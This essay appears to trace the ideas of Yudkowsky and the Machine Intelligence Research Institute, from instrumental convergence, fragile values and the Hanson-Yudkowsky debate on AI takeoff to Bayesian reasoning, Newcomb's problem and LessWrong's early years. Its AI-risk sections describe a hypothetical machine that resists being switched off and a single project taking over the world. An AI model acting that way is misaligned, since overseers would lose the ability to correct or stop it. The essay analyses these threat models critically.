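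A more serious limitation is that the argument describes an agent that pursues one outcome without limit, plans over the whole future, and can carry out its plans without being stopped. Almost everyone could use more money, yet few people try to seize their country's treasury, because most would fail and many think it would be wrong. A machine that was weak, or whose only goal was to finish one task by a set date, might achieve its goal most efficiently by following instructions. Omohundro himself said that the drives would be "present unless explicitly counteracted". The danger therefore depends on how hard the drives are to counteract and how much more powerful the machine is than everyone around it.

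### Why almost right might not be good enough

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrated the complexity of human values by imagining a device that can make any outcome you specify more likely. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask the device to increase the distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building. You wanted her out alive, so you add that condition, but she might still survive with terrible injuries. You might also accept a slightly worse injury to her if it saved a child in the next room. Each condition you add exposes something else you left out. People rarely need to state such conditions to each other because other people already share the values behind them.

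*Value is Fragile* (2009) asks what would happen if a machine had nearly all human values but lacked one. Yudkowsky's example was a mind that cared about happiness, beauty and discovery but never got bored. Such a mind might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He concluded that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail.

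Developers can train a system on examples instead of writing everything down, but it may learn something other than what they intended. The 2006 draft illustrates this with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to recognise photographs of camouflaged tanks. The network did perfectly on photographs it had not seen before but failed in the field, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but real systems can pass every test with this kind of flaw, which appears only when conditions change.

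The boredom example shows less than Yudkowsky took from it. He removed one value completely and then gave the machine unlimited power to act on the rest. A machine that valued variety a little less than we do might produce a slightly duller future. People also differ in what they value, and most of us would not call a future that followed our neighbour's values worthless. So there is some room for error, though nobody knows how much. There is more room if people can correct the machine before it becomes too powerful to stop. Fragility, like instrumental convergence, is most frightening if the intelligence explosion is fast and produces a single winner.

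### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson doubted this, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. MIRI later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the scenario he expected, in which one project, perhaps one machine, improves itself so quickly that within weeks or less it is far more capable than the rest of the world combined. Hanson thought AI would bring enormous change, but the growth would be spread over a whole economy of firms and machines that traded with one another and copied each other's ideas.

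Hanson opened with an imaginary start-up called UberTool, which seeks investment to build tools for making better tools. It plans to keep them all to itself, use each one to improve the others, and then suddenly take over much of the world's industry. Hanson argued that an investor would not take this plan seriously, because real firms buy most of their tools from others and grow faster by trading than by keeping everything in-house. He then pointed out that Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had tried something similar. In the 1960s, Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would make his team better at building computer tools. His ideas changed the world, but other people spread them, and his team never pulled ahead of everyone else.

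Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was incomplete, because better text editing made the team somewhat more productive but didn't improve the human brains that did the hard thinking. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the system that does the designing.

Hanson drew his positive evidence from economic history. He roughly estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Farming thus made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it almost 70 times faster again. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, which is a bold forecast. But although early farmers and early industrial nations benefited from the earlier changes, no single farm or factory took over the world, and Hanson saw no reason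 why a single AI project would.

Yudkowsky's main evidence came from biology. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in design, and evolution got from our common ancestor to us in a few million years, a short time by its standards. There was no sign that each improvement had become much harder to find than the last. Yet the difference in what the two species have achieved is immense. He also imagined observers watching the Earth before brains existed. Relying on past trends, they would have expected life to go on changing at the pace of natural selection and would not have predicted what brains later did.

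Both men raised good objections. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was reasoning with abstractions he had invented for the purpose and never tested on ordinary cases, where they could be checked. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extending a pattern into conditions that would break it, and the pattern had little behind it, since it was based on only two transitions and the prehistoric figures were guesses. But the biological evidence supports Hanson more than Yudkowsky allowed. As Hanson had noted in 1998, growth sped up enormously while human brains stayed much the same. The speedup came from knowledge that millions of people had built up and shared, which is the kind of growth Hanson described.

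Yudkowsky and Hanson never agreed, and their disagreement has practical consequences. If Yudkowsky is right, the goals of one machine determine the future, so people must get them right the first time. In Hanson's version, a badly designed machine shares an economy with others that can resist it, and people can learn from the failure. They might still lose control of such an economy, but more slowly and with more warning.

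### A toy model of the disagreement

A simple equation, which neither of them used as a forecast, shows what is at issue:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here *I* is the intelligence of whatever is doing the research, *k* sets the initial speed, and *p* describes the returns. If *p* is below 1, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the researcher's ability to find them, so the percentage growth rate falls. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table starts with *I* = 1 and sets *k* at 0.5 a year.

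| Time elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 18 months | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last entry means only that some physical limit would have to stop the growth. The top row matters more, because after six months the three worlds look so similar that someone with slightly noisy data could not tell them apart.

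Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI would either fizzle out or take off, because steady growth requires exactly the right law of diminishing returns. In the model, growth is steady only when *p* is exactly 1. But when *p* is close to 1, growth looks much like steady growth for a long time. With *p* = 1.1, it takes twenty years to run away.

Hanson can accept that *p* is above 1, since his history of the economy shows growth speeding up. He would say that *I* belongs to the economy as a whole. A project that gets most of its improvements from outsiders cannot get far ahead of them, whatever the value of *p*.

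In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the dispute as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. He reviewed the records of human evolution, chess programs and computer chips, judged that the returns looked high enough for an intelligence explosion, and asked for better models that people could test against such records.

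The Korea Times opinion article *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues that the research staff needed to double the density of computer chips has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Density doubled about 20 times over that period, so chips became roughly a million times denser while the next doubling became only 18 times harder. The increase in researchers, taken alone, suggests strongly diminishing returns. But if the chips had been doing the research, and research effort had risen in step with their density, effort would have far outrun difficulty, and *p* would have been about 1.8.

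That supposition is very generous, because research also needs experiments, materials and factories. The article gives the example of the Manhattan Project, where Los Alamos, the workplace of the famous physicists, accounted for 4% of the cost, and the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Even so, the heads of AI companies now take the feedback loop seriously. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that one reason Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave for slowing down was the prospect that AI will soon improve itself without human help.

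### Is intelligence a single quantity?

The model represents intelligence as a number, and some critics think the whole argument goes wrong there. The best known is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who spoke at the Institute's last Summit. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about the danger from AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport, and explained his doubts in the letter. He objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people and finally an all-knowing machine. He argued that an intelligent system is a mechanism that handles some kinds of problem well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

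Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that his argument needs no more philosophy than that. He cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering. He compared Pinker's objection to a joke paper from 2017, which argued that no machine could be larger than a human because some things are tall and others are wide. A cruise ship is bigger than both a short, fat person and a tall, thin one, even if it may be unclear which person is bigger. Alexander also reminded Pinker of his doubts in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that the models would get much better, and noted that a later model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

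Alexander is right that, for a machine to be dangerous in the way the Institute feared, it has to be better than people at the things that confer power, such as research, planning and persuasion, and that the argument as a whole does not depend on giving it an intelligence score. Uneven abilities are only temporarily reassuring, because a machine that keeps improving will eventually surpass people even at what it does worst.

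The objection is stronger against the claim of an explosion. Saying that one model is cleverer than another only requires ranking them, but saying that intelligence is growing exponentially requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes this complaint about people who describe successive models as a preschooler, a schoolchild and a clever teenager. In the toy model, the column for *p* = 2 becomes infinite after two years. If intelligence is measured by 1 − 1/*I* instead, the same machine climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1, which does not look explosive. Claims about the speed of an explosion must therefore refer to something countable, such as how many months a given piece of research takes.

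A factor common to many test scores does not rebut Pinker's point about observation and experiment either. Models may improve together on everything examiners can mark quickly, and much more slowly on questions that take ten years of clinical trials to settle. This is close to Hanson's argument, and it is a stronger objection to a takeover within weeks than to one over several decades.

Pinker also objected, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He wrote that being clever does not mean wanting anything in particular. This is very nearly the orthogonality thesis, which the Institute used to reach the opposite conclusion. The two positions differ over instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off even though it has no wish to dominate anybody, and a critic has to explain why it would not resist.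 In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute at length. Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, gave him a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, but deducted half of it because he needed fifty pages.

### Astronomical stakes and Pascal's mugging

Someone who doubts the four premises might still think the danger worth a great deal of effort, because so much is at stake. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that the stars in our local supercluster could support about 10³⁸ human lives a century if people spread out among them and lived as computer simulations. Each century of delay therefore loses that many possible lives, and the Institute's founders had once argued for hurrying on similar grounds. But extinction would lose far more than delay,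 because the stars will last for billions of years. If we have a billion years to use them, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. By this reckoning, it would be worth waiting ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

The calculation assumes that creating a happy person is as good as benefiting an existing one to the same extent, which many philosophers reject. Another problem, which troubled Yudkowsky, is that multiplying 10³⁸ lives by almost any probability, however small, gives an enormous number.

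He posed the puzzle in 2007, in *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger. You are almost sure the stranger is lying. But to reasonably ignore the threat, you would have to think it less likely than about one in 3↑↑↑↑3, and it is hard to see what could justify such confidence.

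The puzzle is worse for the ideal reasoner that Yudkowsky had in mind, which gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability. A hypothesis that takes *n* bits to write down gets a probability of roughly 1 in 2ⁿ. "3↑↑↑↑3" takes only a few symbols, so a mugger can make the threat vastly larger by adding an arrow, while its probability falls only slightly. An AI that simply maximised expected value would hand its resources to whoever made the largest threat. Yudkowsky was sure that he would not pay, and took this to mean that the theory was missing something.

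Hanson suggested a remedy. If *N* people's lives depend on one person's choice, then very few people can be in a position to make such a choice, and your chance of being one of them is about 1 in *N*. Multiplying the *N* lives by this probability cancels out the huge number. But Yudkowsky showed in 2013 that someone who reasons this way can never change their mind. Even if the mugger tore open the sky and showed them the victims, this would not be nearly enough evidence to overcome odds of one in 3↑↑↑↑3. The remedy also threatens Bostrom's argument that the fate of 10³⁸ lives per century depends on people alive today, because by Hanson's rule we should be very suspicious of any theory that makes us so important.

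Yudkowsky denied that the case for working on AI was a Pascal's mugging. He argued in 2009 that a wager is suspect when the probability is tiny, and that large stakes alone do not make it so. He thought the chance of disaster was high, and many people who know the subject now think it is at least not negligible. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, summarised by Noahpinion, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something about as bad was between 5% and 10%.

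But a donor to the Institute also needed to estimate how likely its work was to change the outcome. That probability might be small even if the danger was great, and a donation might even do harm, as Hassabis's meeting with Thiel suggests. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell raised such doubts in May 2012, in the most influential critique the Institute had yet received.

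## 2006 to 2009: the Sequences and their theory of good reasoning

Yudkowsky spent the early 2000s trying to interest people in Friendly AI and mostly failed. In a 2011 interview he described those years as "beating my head against the wall". He had decided that people could not follow the advanced arguments until somebody taught them the basics of reasoning. He joked that AI research could not compete for donations with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless donors understood ideas like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much for a few victims as for many. In one experiment, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. Someone with this tendency may feel little difference between a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everybody. Yudkowsky thought that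 teaching the basics had also helped recruitment, and said the Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started.

Yudkowsky began writing about reasoning before he had a blog. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a tutorial on probability in 2003, a longer essay on technical explanation in 2005, and "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" in January 2006. That November, he and Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the ways people fool themselves. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for about two years and arranged many of the posts in series, which readers came to call the Sequences. He moved to the new LessWrong site in 2009.

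The 2015 book *Rationality* collects 333 of these essays and five older ones, reordered and lightly edited by Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI. They cover statistics, evolution, the meaning of words, quantum physics and ethics, but Yudkowsky wrote in the preface that "it is all, in the end, one thing". That thing was largely probability theory, and most of the advice in the essays on belief applies a single equation.

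### Bayes' theorem

The 2003 tutorial, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, opens with a medical problem. Of women aged forty who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Most doctors say between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% of them get the right answer. It is easiest to find by imagining 10,000 women.

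| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women who test positive, 80, or 7.8%, have cancer. Doctors who give 80% as the answer are confusing the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer, and forgetting how many women are healthy. When researchers gave doctors the problem as counts of women instead of percentages, 46% solved it.

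Bayes' theorem is the general form of this calculation:

P(A|X) = P(X|A) × P(A) / [P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)]

Here A is the hypothesis (she has cancer), X is the evidence (a positive test), ¬ means "not", and P(A|X) is the probability of A given X. P(A), the probability before the test, is called the prior.

The arithmetic is simpler with odds. The odds of cancer start at 1 to 99. A positive result is 80/9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely if the woman has cancer as if she doesn't, so the odds become 8.3 to 99, a probability of 7.8%, as before. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the evidence. If a second, independent test has a ratio of 18 and also comes back positive, the probability rises to 60%. Yudkowsky also describes a useless test, which comes back positive for 80% of women with cancer and 80% of women without it. Its ratio is 1, so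 a positive result doesn't change the probability of cancer.

Evidence for a theory is therefore strong when it would be surprising if the theory were false. Wet grass is expected after rain, but it is weak evidence of rain if a sprinkler could also have caused it. Yudkowsky thought this also explained what the philosopher Karl Popper got right in holding that experiments can refute a theory but never confirm it. Even when a theory predicts a result with near certainty, rival theories may predict it too, so a successful prediction usually gives a modest likelihood ratio. But if a theory gives a result a chance of one in a million and its rivals give it one in a hundred, that result counts against the theory by 10,000 to 1. Refutation is usually stronger than confirmation, but on this account both are matters of degree.

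Yudkowsky wrote that a Bayesian revolution was "dethroning" Popper. In *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman complained about people who treat Bayesian and Popperian reasoning as rivals. Statisticians like Gelman use Bayes' theorem to fit a model and then look for data the model cannot explain, as Popper would have advised. They need the second step because the theorem only divides probability among hypotheses somebody has thought of. Yudkowsky's own example of Newton's theory of gravity shows the problem. The theory passed test after test, and no calculation could have included Einstein's alternative before Einstein thought of it.

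### Three rules for honest thinking

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* is Yudkowsky's name for a consequence of the theorem. Before you look at the evidence, the average of the beliefs you might end up with must equal the belief you have now:

P(A) = P(A|X) × P(X) + P(A|¬X) × P(¬X)

In the screening example, a woman has a 10.3% chance of testing positive, which would raise her probability of cancer from 1% to 7.8%, and an 89.7% chance of testing negative, which would lower it to 0.2%. Weighted by the probability of each result, the rise and the fall cancel exactly, so if a positive result would worry her, a negative one has to reassure her at least a little.

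This was not new, and statisticians call it the law of total expectation. Yudkowsky's contribution was to use it to catch people cheating in their reasoning. His example was the witch trials described in 1631 by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm as proof too. Someone who saw only one trial would have heard half of each argument, and it might have sounded reasonable.

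A belief that fits every possible observation doesn't help you predict anything. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Yudkowsky imagined an English professor who teaches that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is a "retropositional author", as shown by his "alienated resublimation". Students can repeat this and pass the exam without having any idea what they will find in the books. Yudkowsky suggested asking which experiences any belief predicts and, better still, which it rules out. Two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there would expect a tape recorder to pick up the same thing, so they are arguing about the meaning of the word "sound".

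He accepted beliefs about unseen things as long as they connected to experience somewhere. For example, you need a belief about gravity, which is invisible, to predict when you will hear a bowling ball hit the ground after you drop it from a 120-metre building.

The third rule, from *The Bottom Line*, is to weigh the evidence before reaching a conclusion. Two boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B. A curious person lists the signs on both boxes before writing down an estimate. The arguer's conclusion depends on who paid him rather than on what the boxes contain, and the arguments he adds afterwards can't change that. People also reason this way in private. A driver who hears his brakes squeal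 and doesn't want to pay for repairs may think of good reasons to wait, but the rule he is really following is "Never repair anything expensive."

This is excellent advice for checking yourself but hard to apply to anyone else. In a comment on *The Bottom Line*, Hanson asked how a reader could tell whether an author had written the conclusion first or last. A later LessWrong post, *Against the Bottom Line*, objected that the essay gets the psychology wrong. It argued that most people reach a conclusion by intuition, then look for reasons and check them, and that they go wrong mainly by ending the check too early when they like the answer. This seems right, and it suggests a gentler rule that you may write the conclusion first if you are really prepared to reject it.

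Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences to teach reasoning, partly so that people would come to share his view of AI. That is a reason to check whether the lessons count as much against the Institute's own claims as against other people's. It does not make the lessons wrong, and he warned readers not to dismiss an argument merely because a clever arguer had made it.

### Reductionism

Yudkowsky also wanted to change what readers thought the world was made of. In *Reductionism* he recalled meeting a man who said he had been a naval gunner and insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells because shells obey Newton's laws. Yudkowsky replied that relativity always gives the more accurate answer but takes longer to calculate. The gunner used Newton's laws to calculate the paths of shells, and had wrongly concluded that the shells themselves followed those laws instead of relativity.

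Engineers describe a Boeing 747 in terms of wings and lift, and physicists describe it in terms of quarks. Yudkowsky held that these levels exist only in our descriptions, and that reality consists only of elementary fields and the laws they follow. In his view, the 747 does have wings, but "wing" summarizes what a great many particles are doing, and the laws of physics include no separate term for it.

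A reader in a later LessWrong discussion, *[SEQ RERUN] Reductionism*, objected that you can trace the aeroplane down to its particles but cannot start from the particles and arrive at the aeroplane. The objection is fair as an account of how scientists work, since nobody could discover aerodynamics just by studying the equations for quarks. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what exists, and he had already said that a calculation at that level would be hopelessly long. Conscious experience is a harder case, because many philosophers doubt that a complete physical description would capture everything about it.

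The Institute cared most about how this idea applied to minds. If thinking is something that physical parts do, it requires no special ingredient that a machine must lack. It also follows that neither kindness nor the human reflex to retaliate will appear in a machine by accident.

### Many worlds, and the quarrel with science

In the spring of 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a long series on quantum mechanics, which remains the most disputed part of the Sequences. Physicists describe a particle by a wave function, which can cover several possible outcomes at once, but whoever measures the particle sees only one. On the textbook view, the measurement makes the wave function "collapse" to that outcome. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that it never collapses, and that the other possibilities vanish only to our perception (Quanta Magazine, 2018). In this many-worlds interpretation, the observer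 becomes part of the wave function, every outcome happens, and a different version of the observer sees each one.

Yudkowsky thought many-worlds was obviously right because it was simpler than collapse, even though most people feel that countless universes are more complicated than one. He measured a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce its predictions. The programs for many-worlds and collapse both contain the equation that everyone already accepts, but the one for collapse also needs an extra rule that deletes most of the results. Scott Alexander defended this reasoning in *More Intuition-Building On Non-Empirical Science* (2019), arguing that a good theory has few "extra moving parts" and that the number of things it implies doesn't matter.

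Yudkowsky used the physics to show a clear case in which Bayesian reasoning and ordinary scientific practice give different answers. Scientists wait for an experiment to decide between theories, so when two theories predict the same results, they tend to keep the one that came first. A Bayesian must favour the simpler one straight away. The Institute needed a justification like this for going beyond experiment, since nobody could test a superintelligence before building one.

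One might object that many-worlds fails Yudkowsky's test that beliefs should "pay rent" by predicting experiences, since collapse predicts nearly the same ones. *Beyond Falsifiability*, a 2018 paper on cosmology, describes the general complaint that a theory of unobservable universes is not science. Yudkowsky answered that we already believe in things we can never observe. If a spaceship travels so far that the expansion of the universe prevents its light from ever reaching us, we don't suppose it has ceased to exist, because that would require an additional law. In his view, the test applies to the law, and we then accept whatever the law implies, including things we can't observe.

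That is a good answer to the charge that many-worlds is meaningless, but it does not make the theory certain. Yudkowsky had compared the case for many-worlds to the case for Copernicanism. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, called the inference to many worlds much more "brittle". It is hard to imagine a discovery that would put the Earth back at the centre of the solar system, but we know roughly what would restore a single world, namely a physical process that really makes wave functions collapse. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that three of the most radical Bayesians in physics, Caves, Fuchs and Schack, all reject many-worlds.

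The program for many-worlds may also not be much shorter than those for its rivals, because to predict what an observer will actually see, it needs a rule for turning the wave function into probabilities. Suppose an experiment shows a red light two times out of three and a green light the rest. If both outcomes always happen, as many-worlds holds, it is unclear what it means to say that red is twice as likely. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a serious mystery. When Nature surveyed more than 1,100 physicists in 2025, 15% favoured many-worlds and 36% the Copenhagen view. Yudkowsky was therefore defending a respectable minority position, but with more confidence than his argument supports.

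### Torture and dust specks

In October 2007 Yudkowsky asked his readers whether it was worse for one person to be horribly tortured for fifty years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, irritating for a moment and then forgotten. That number, an exponential tower of 7.6 trillion threes, is unimaginably large but far smaller than the number of victims in Pascal's mugging, a puzzle he had posted eleven days earlier. Most commenters preferred the specks to the torture. Hanson said the specks were obviously worse, and Yudkowsky agreed.

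Yudkowsky gave his argument in a later essay. He argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured for fifty years than for a googol of people (10¹⁰⁰) to be tortured for fifty years less one second. Each further step takes another second off the torture and multiplies the number of victims by a googol, which he again considered worse. After about 1.6 billion steps, the torture lasts one second and the number of victims is a 1 followed by about 158 billion zeros. A few more steps reduce the second of torture to a speck of dust, and the number of people required is still vastly smaller than 3↑↑↑3. If every step makes things worse, the specks must be worse than the torture.

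There are three main replies to this argument. Some philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, deny that "worse than" has to carry over from step to step in this way. Others hold that at some point a harm becomes so slight that no number of such harms can outweigh a serious one, though they have to say where that point lies and why one second makes such a difference there. The third reply is that harms to different people do not add up, because nobody experiences the total. T. M. Scanlon, a Harvard philosopher, imagined a technician getting painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Scanlon thought we should interrupt the broadcast to rescue him, however many viewers that would annoy.

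Yudkowsky distrusted such intuitions because people have a poor sense of how big large numbers are, as in the example of the birds in the oil ponds. This explains why someone might underestimate the harm of the specks, but it does not show that adding up the harms is correct, because Scanlon claims that even an accurate sense of the number should not change our minds. Yudkowsky also trusted his intuition over multiplication when he refused to pay Pascal's mugger. He could say that the cases differ, since the specks are certain and the mugger's victims almost certainly do not exist, but he had no theory of when to stop multiplying.

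His practical advice was more cautious than the thought experiment suggests. In 2008 he told readers that the end does not justify the means among human beings. He argued that people who calculate that they must hurt a few to help many are usually wrong, because evolution has made us good at finding noble reasons for taking power.

### Newcomb's problem and winning

Another puzzle led him to a definition of rationality. Isaacs and Levinstein describe the standard version in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a highly reliable predictor predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes when you choose whether to take only the opaque box or both.

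Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, so you should take one box. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, people who take one box receive $1,000,000 × *q* on average, and people who take both receive $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*). The average is higher for one box whenever *q* is above 50.05%. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your action matter, so you should take both boxes. Your choice cannot change what is already in the box, and whatever is there, you will have $1,000 more if you take both.

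Yudkowsky would take one box. He thought a theory of rational choice that reliably leaves its followers poorer is flawed, and that anyone who envies irrational people their winnings should change theories. He summed this up as "rationalists should win". He also rejected the evidential theory, because it would recommend chewing gum if people who chew it tend to have a gene that protects them from cancer, even though chewing gum doesn't give anyone the gene. He wanted a theory that recommends taking one box but doesn't recommend chewing gum, and MIRI later worked on one.

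Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the game is set up to reward irrationality. Allan Gibbard and William Harper pointed out in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. When someone who takes both boxes makes the choice, the million is already missing, so they could not have won it by choosing differently. Nearly everyone agrees that you should want to be the kind of person who takes one box, if you can arrange it before the prediction. They disagree about whether this makes it rational to give up $1,000 afterwards. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

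The slogan was useful against people who valued correct procedure more than results. It is less useful as a guide to action, because you usually learn which choice wins only after making it, and winning the lottery does not show that buying a ticket was wise. Yudkowsky saw this problem and rephrased the slogan in 2009 as "systematized winning". In the preface to *Rationality*, he later listed the Sequences' neglect of rational action among his biggest mistakes, along with teaching the theory without ways to practise it.

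### What was borrowed

Very little of the theory was original. Yudkowsky took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes the idea that probability theory extends logic, and that a probability describes someone's knowledge rather than the thing itself. A coin that has landed under a cup is already heads or tails, and the 50% describes the observer's uncertainty. Jaynes called confusing the two the mind projection fallacy, and Yudkowsky's reductionism applies the same idea to wings and quarks. Kahneman and Tversky supplied the catalogue of biases. The use of counts in the mammography problem came from experiments by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, who was Kahneman and Tversky's leading critic.

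Philosophers had also anticipated Yudkowsky's ideas. In a 2012 LessWrong post called "Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia", Muehlhauser argued that the essays matched mainstream work far more often than their few citations suggested. Some of the psychology in them has not held up. In the 2010s, other laboratories failed to reproduce many famous findings on "priming", in which a passing exposure to a word or image supposedly changes people's behaviour. The basic results on probability judgment held up much better.

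Yudkowsky's contribution was mostly in how he taught these ideas. University courses taught statistics, the psychology of error, and philosophy of science separately, as facts about science or other people. He presented them as one skill, with memorable names and stories, and asked readers to apply it to their own favourite beliefs. The application to AI was also his own.

### Can anybody reason this way?

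An obvious objection is that people cannot do the calculations. Describing 30 yes-or-no facts completely, with all the ways they might depend on one another, takes over a billion probabilities (2³⁰ − 1). Everyday life involves far more than 30 facts, so even a computer must take shortcuts.

Yudkowsky never claimed that people could reason exactly as Bayes's theorem prescribes. In *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* he compared the theorem to the laws of thermodynamics, which limit how much work any engine can do. No real engine reaches that limit, but an engineer who knows it can see where an engine wastes heat. Similarly, someone who knows the theorem can notice that they have ignored the prior, or have not asked how likely the evidence would be if they were wrong. Cognitive scientists make a related distinction when they use a Bayesian model to specify a person's goals, information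 and prior knowledge but leave open what process the mind uses (Smith and Vul, 2014).

This answers the objection about arithmetic, but the thermodynamic comparison makes the problem look a little easier than it is. A person thinking about politics or a new technology usually can't measure how far their reasoning falls short of the ideal, as an engineer can with an engine. Correcting one error may also make the final judgment worse if that error had been cancelling out another.

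It is also unclear where the priors should come from. The tutorial answers with a joke ("Never ask that question"), then says that priors are true or false like anything else and that researchers can check them. Researchers can do this for breast cancer by counting patients, but they have no comparable data on superintelligence. In 2008 Yudkowsky advised against making up numerical probabilities without a numerical method, so on the subject he cared about most, his readers could apply the rules of thumb but could not do the calculation.

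A debate on Overcoming Bias was a small test of how far those rules go. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, the "modesty argument" holds that two honest Bayesians who disagree should take each other's beliefs into account and both end up at the average. Hanson seemed to accept this and Yudkowsky did not. Both knew the theorem well and had spent two years writing about bias on the blog. When they debated the intelligence explosion there at the end of 2008, they could not agree on how to weigh the evidence.

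## 2009 to 2026: LessWrong's growth, decline and rebuilding

Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in early 2009, and that March and April he wrote a final series of essays about what he hoped its readers would do together. According to *The Craft and the Community* (2009), a summary of the series, he wanted to raise the "sanity waterline", the general standard of reasoning in society. He thought religion was only a symptom of poor reasoning, and that if all religious belief vanished overnight, the habits of mind behind it would remain. He asked what one could teach people, without mentioning religion, that would lead them to give it up.

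He also wanted the site to supply able supporters and donors to good causes, including the Institute. In an essay reprinted in *Rationality*, he argued that campaigns as different as atheism and marijuana legalisation all need people who can face an uncomfortable fact, and could therefore share the work of training them. Each cause would lose some recruits to the others and gain some of theirs. For this to work, members had to stop insisting that their own cause was the best, except in a part of the site set aside for that argument. Yudkowsky thought most people would like to do more good than they manage, and that quarrels over priorities make them give less overall. He followed the rule himself at first, and asked members not to discuss AI or the Singularity until the end of April 2009.

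He expected the atheists, programmers and science-fiction fans he was writing for to have trouble cooperating, because they voiced disagreement more readily than agreement. They also demanded too much before they would join anything, as if fifty people were dividing a sum of money and each insisted on 20% of it.

### Votes, karma and the well-kept garden

Anyone with an account can write posts and comment on other people's. Readers vote each contribution up or down, which affects how prominently it appears. The votes an author receives add up to a score called karma.

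Yudkowsky defended this system in his April 2009 essay "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism". He argued that good online communities usually die because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, the regulars feel obliged to correct a foolish newcomer, so he soon dominates the conversation. The members with the highest standards leave first because they have the best alternatives, and their departure lowers the quality further.

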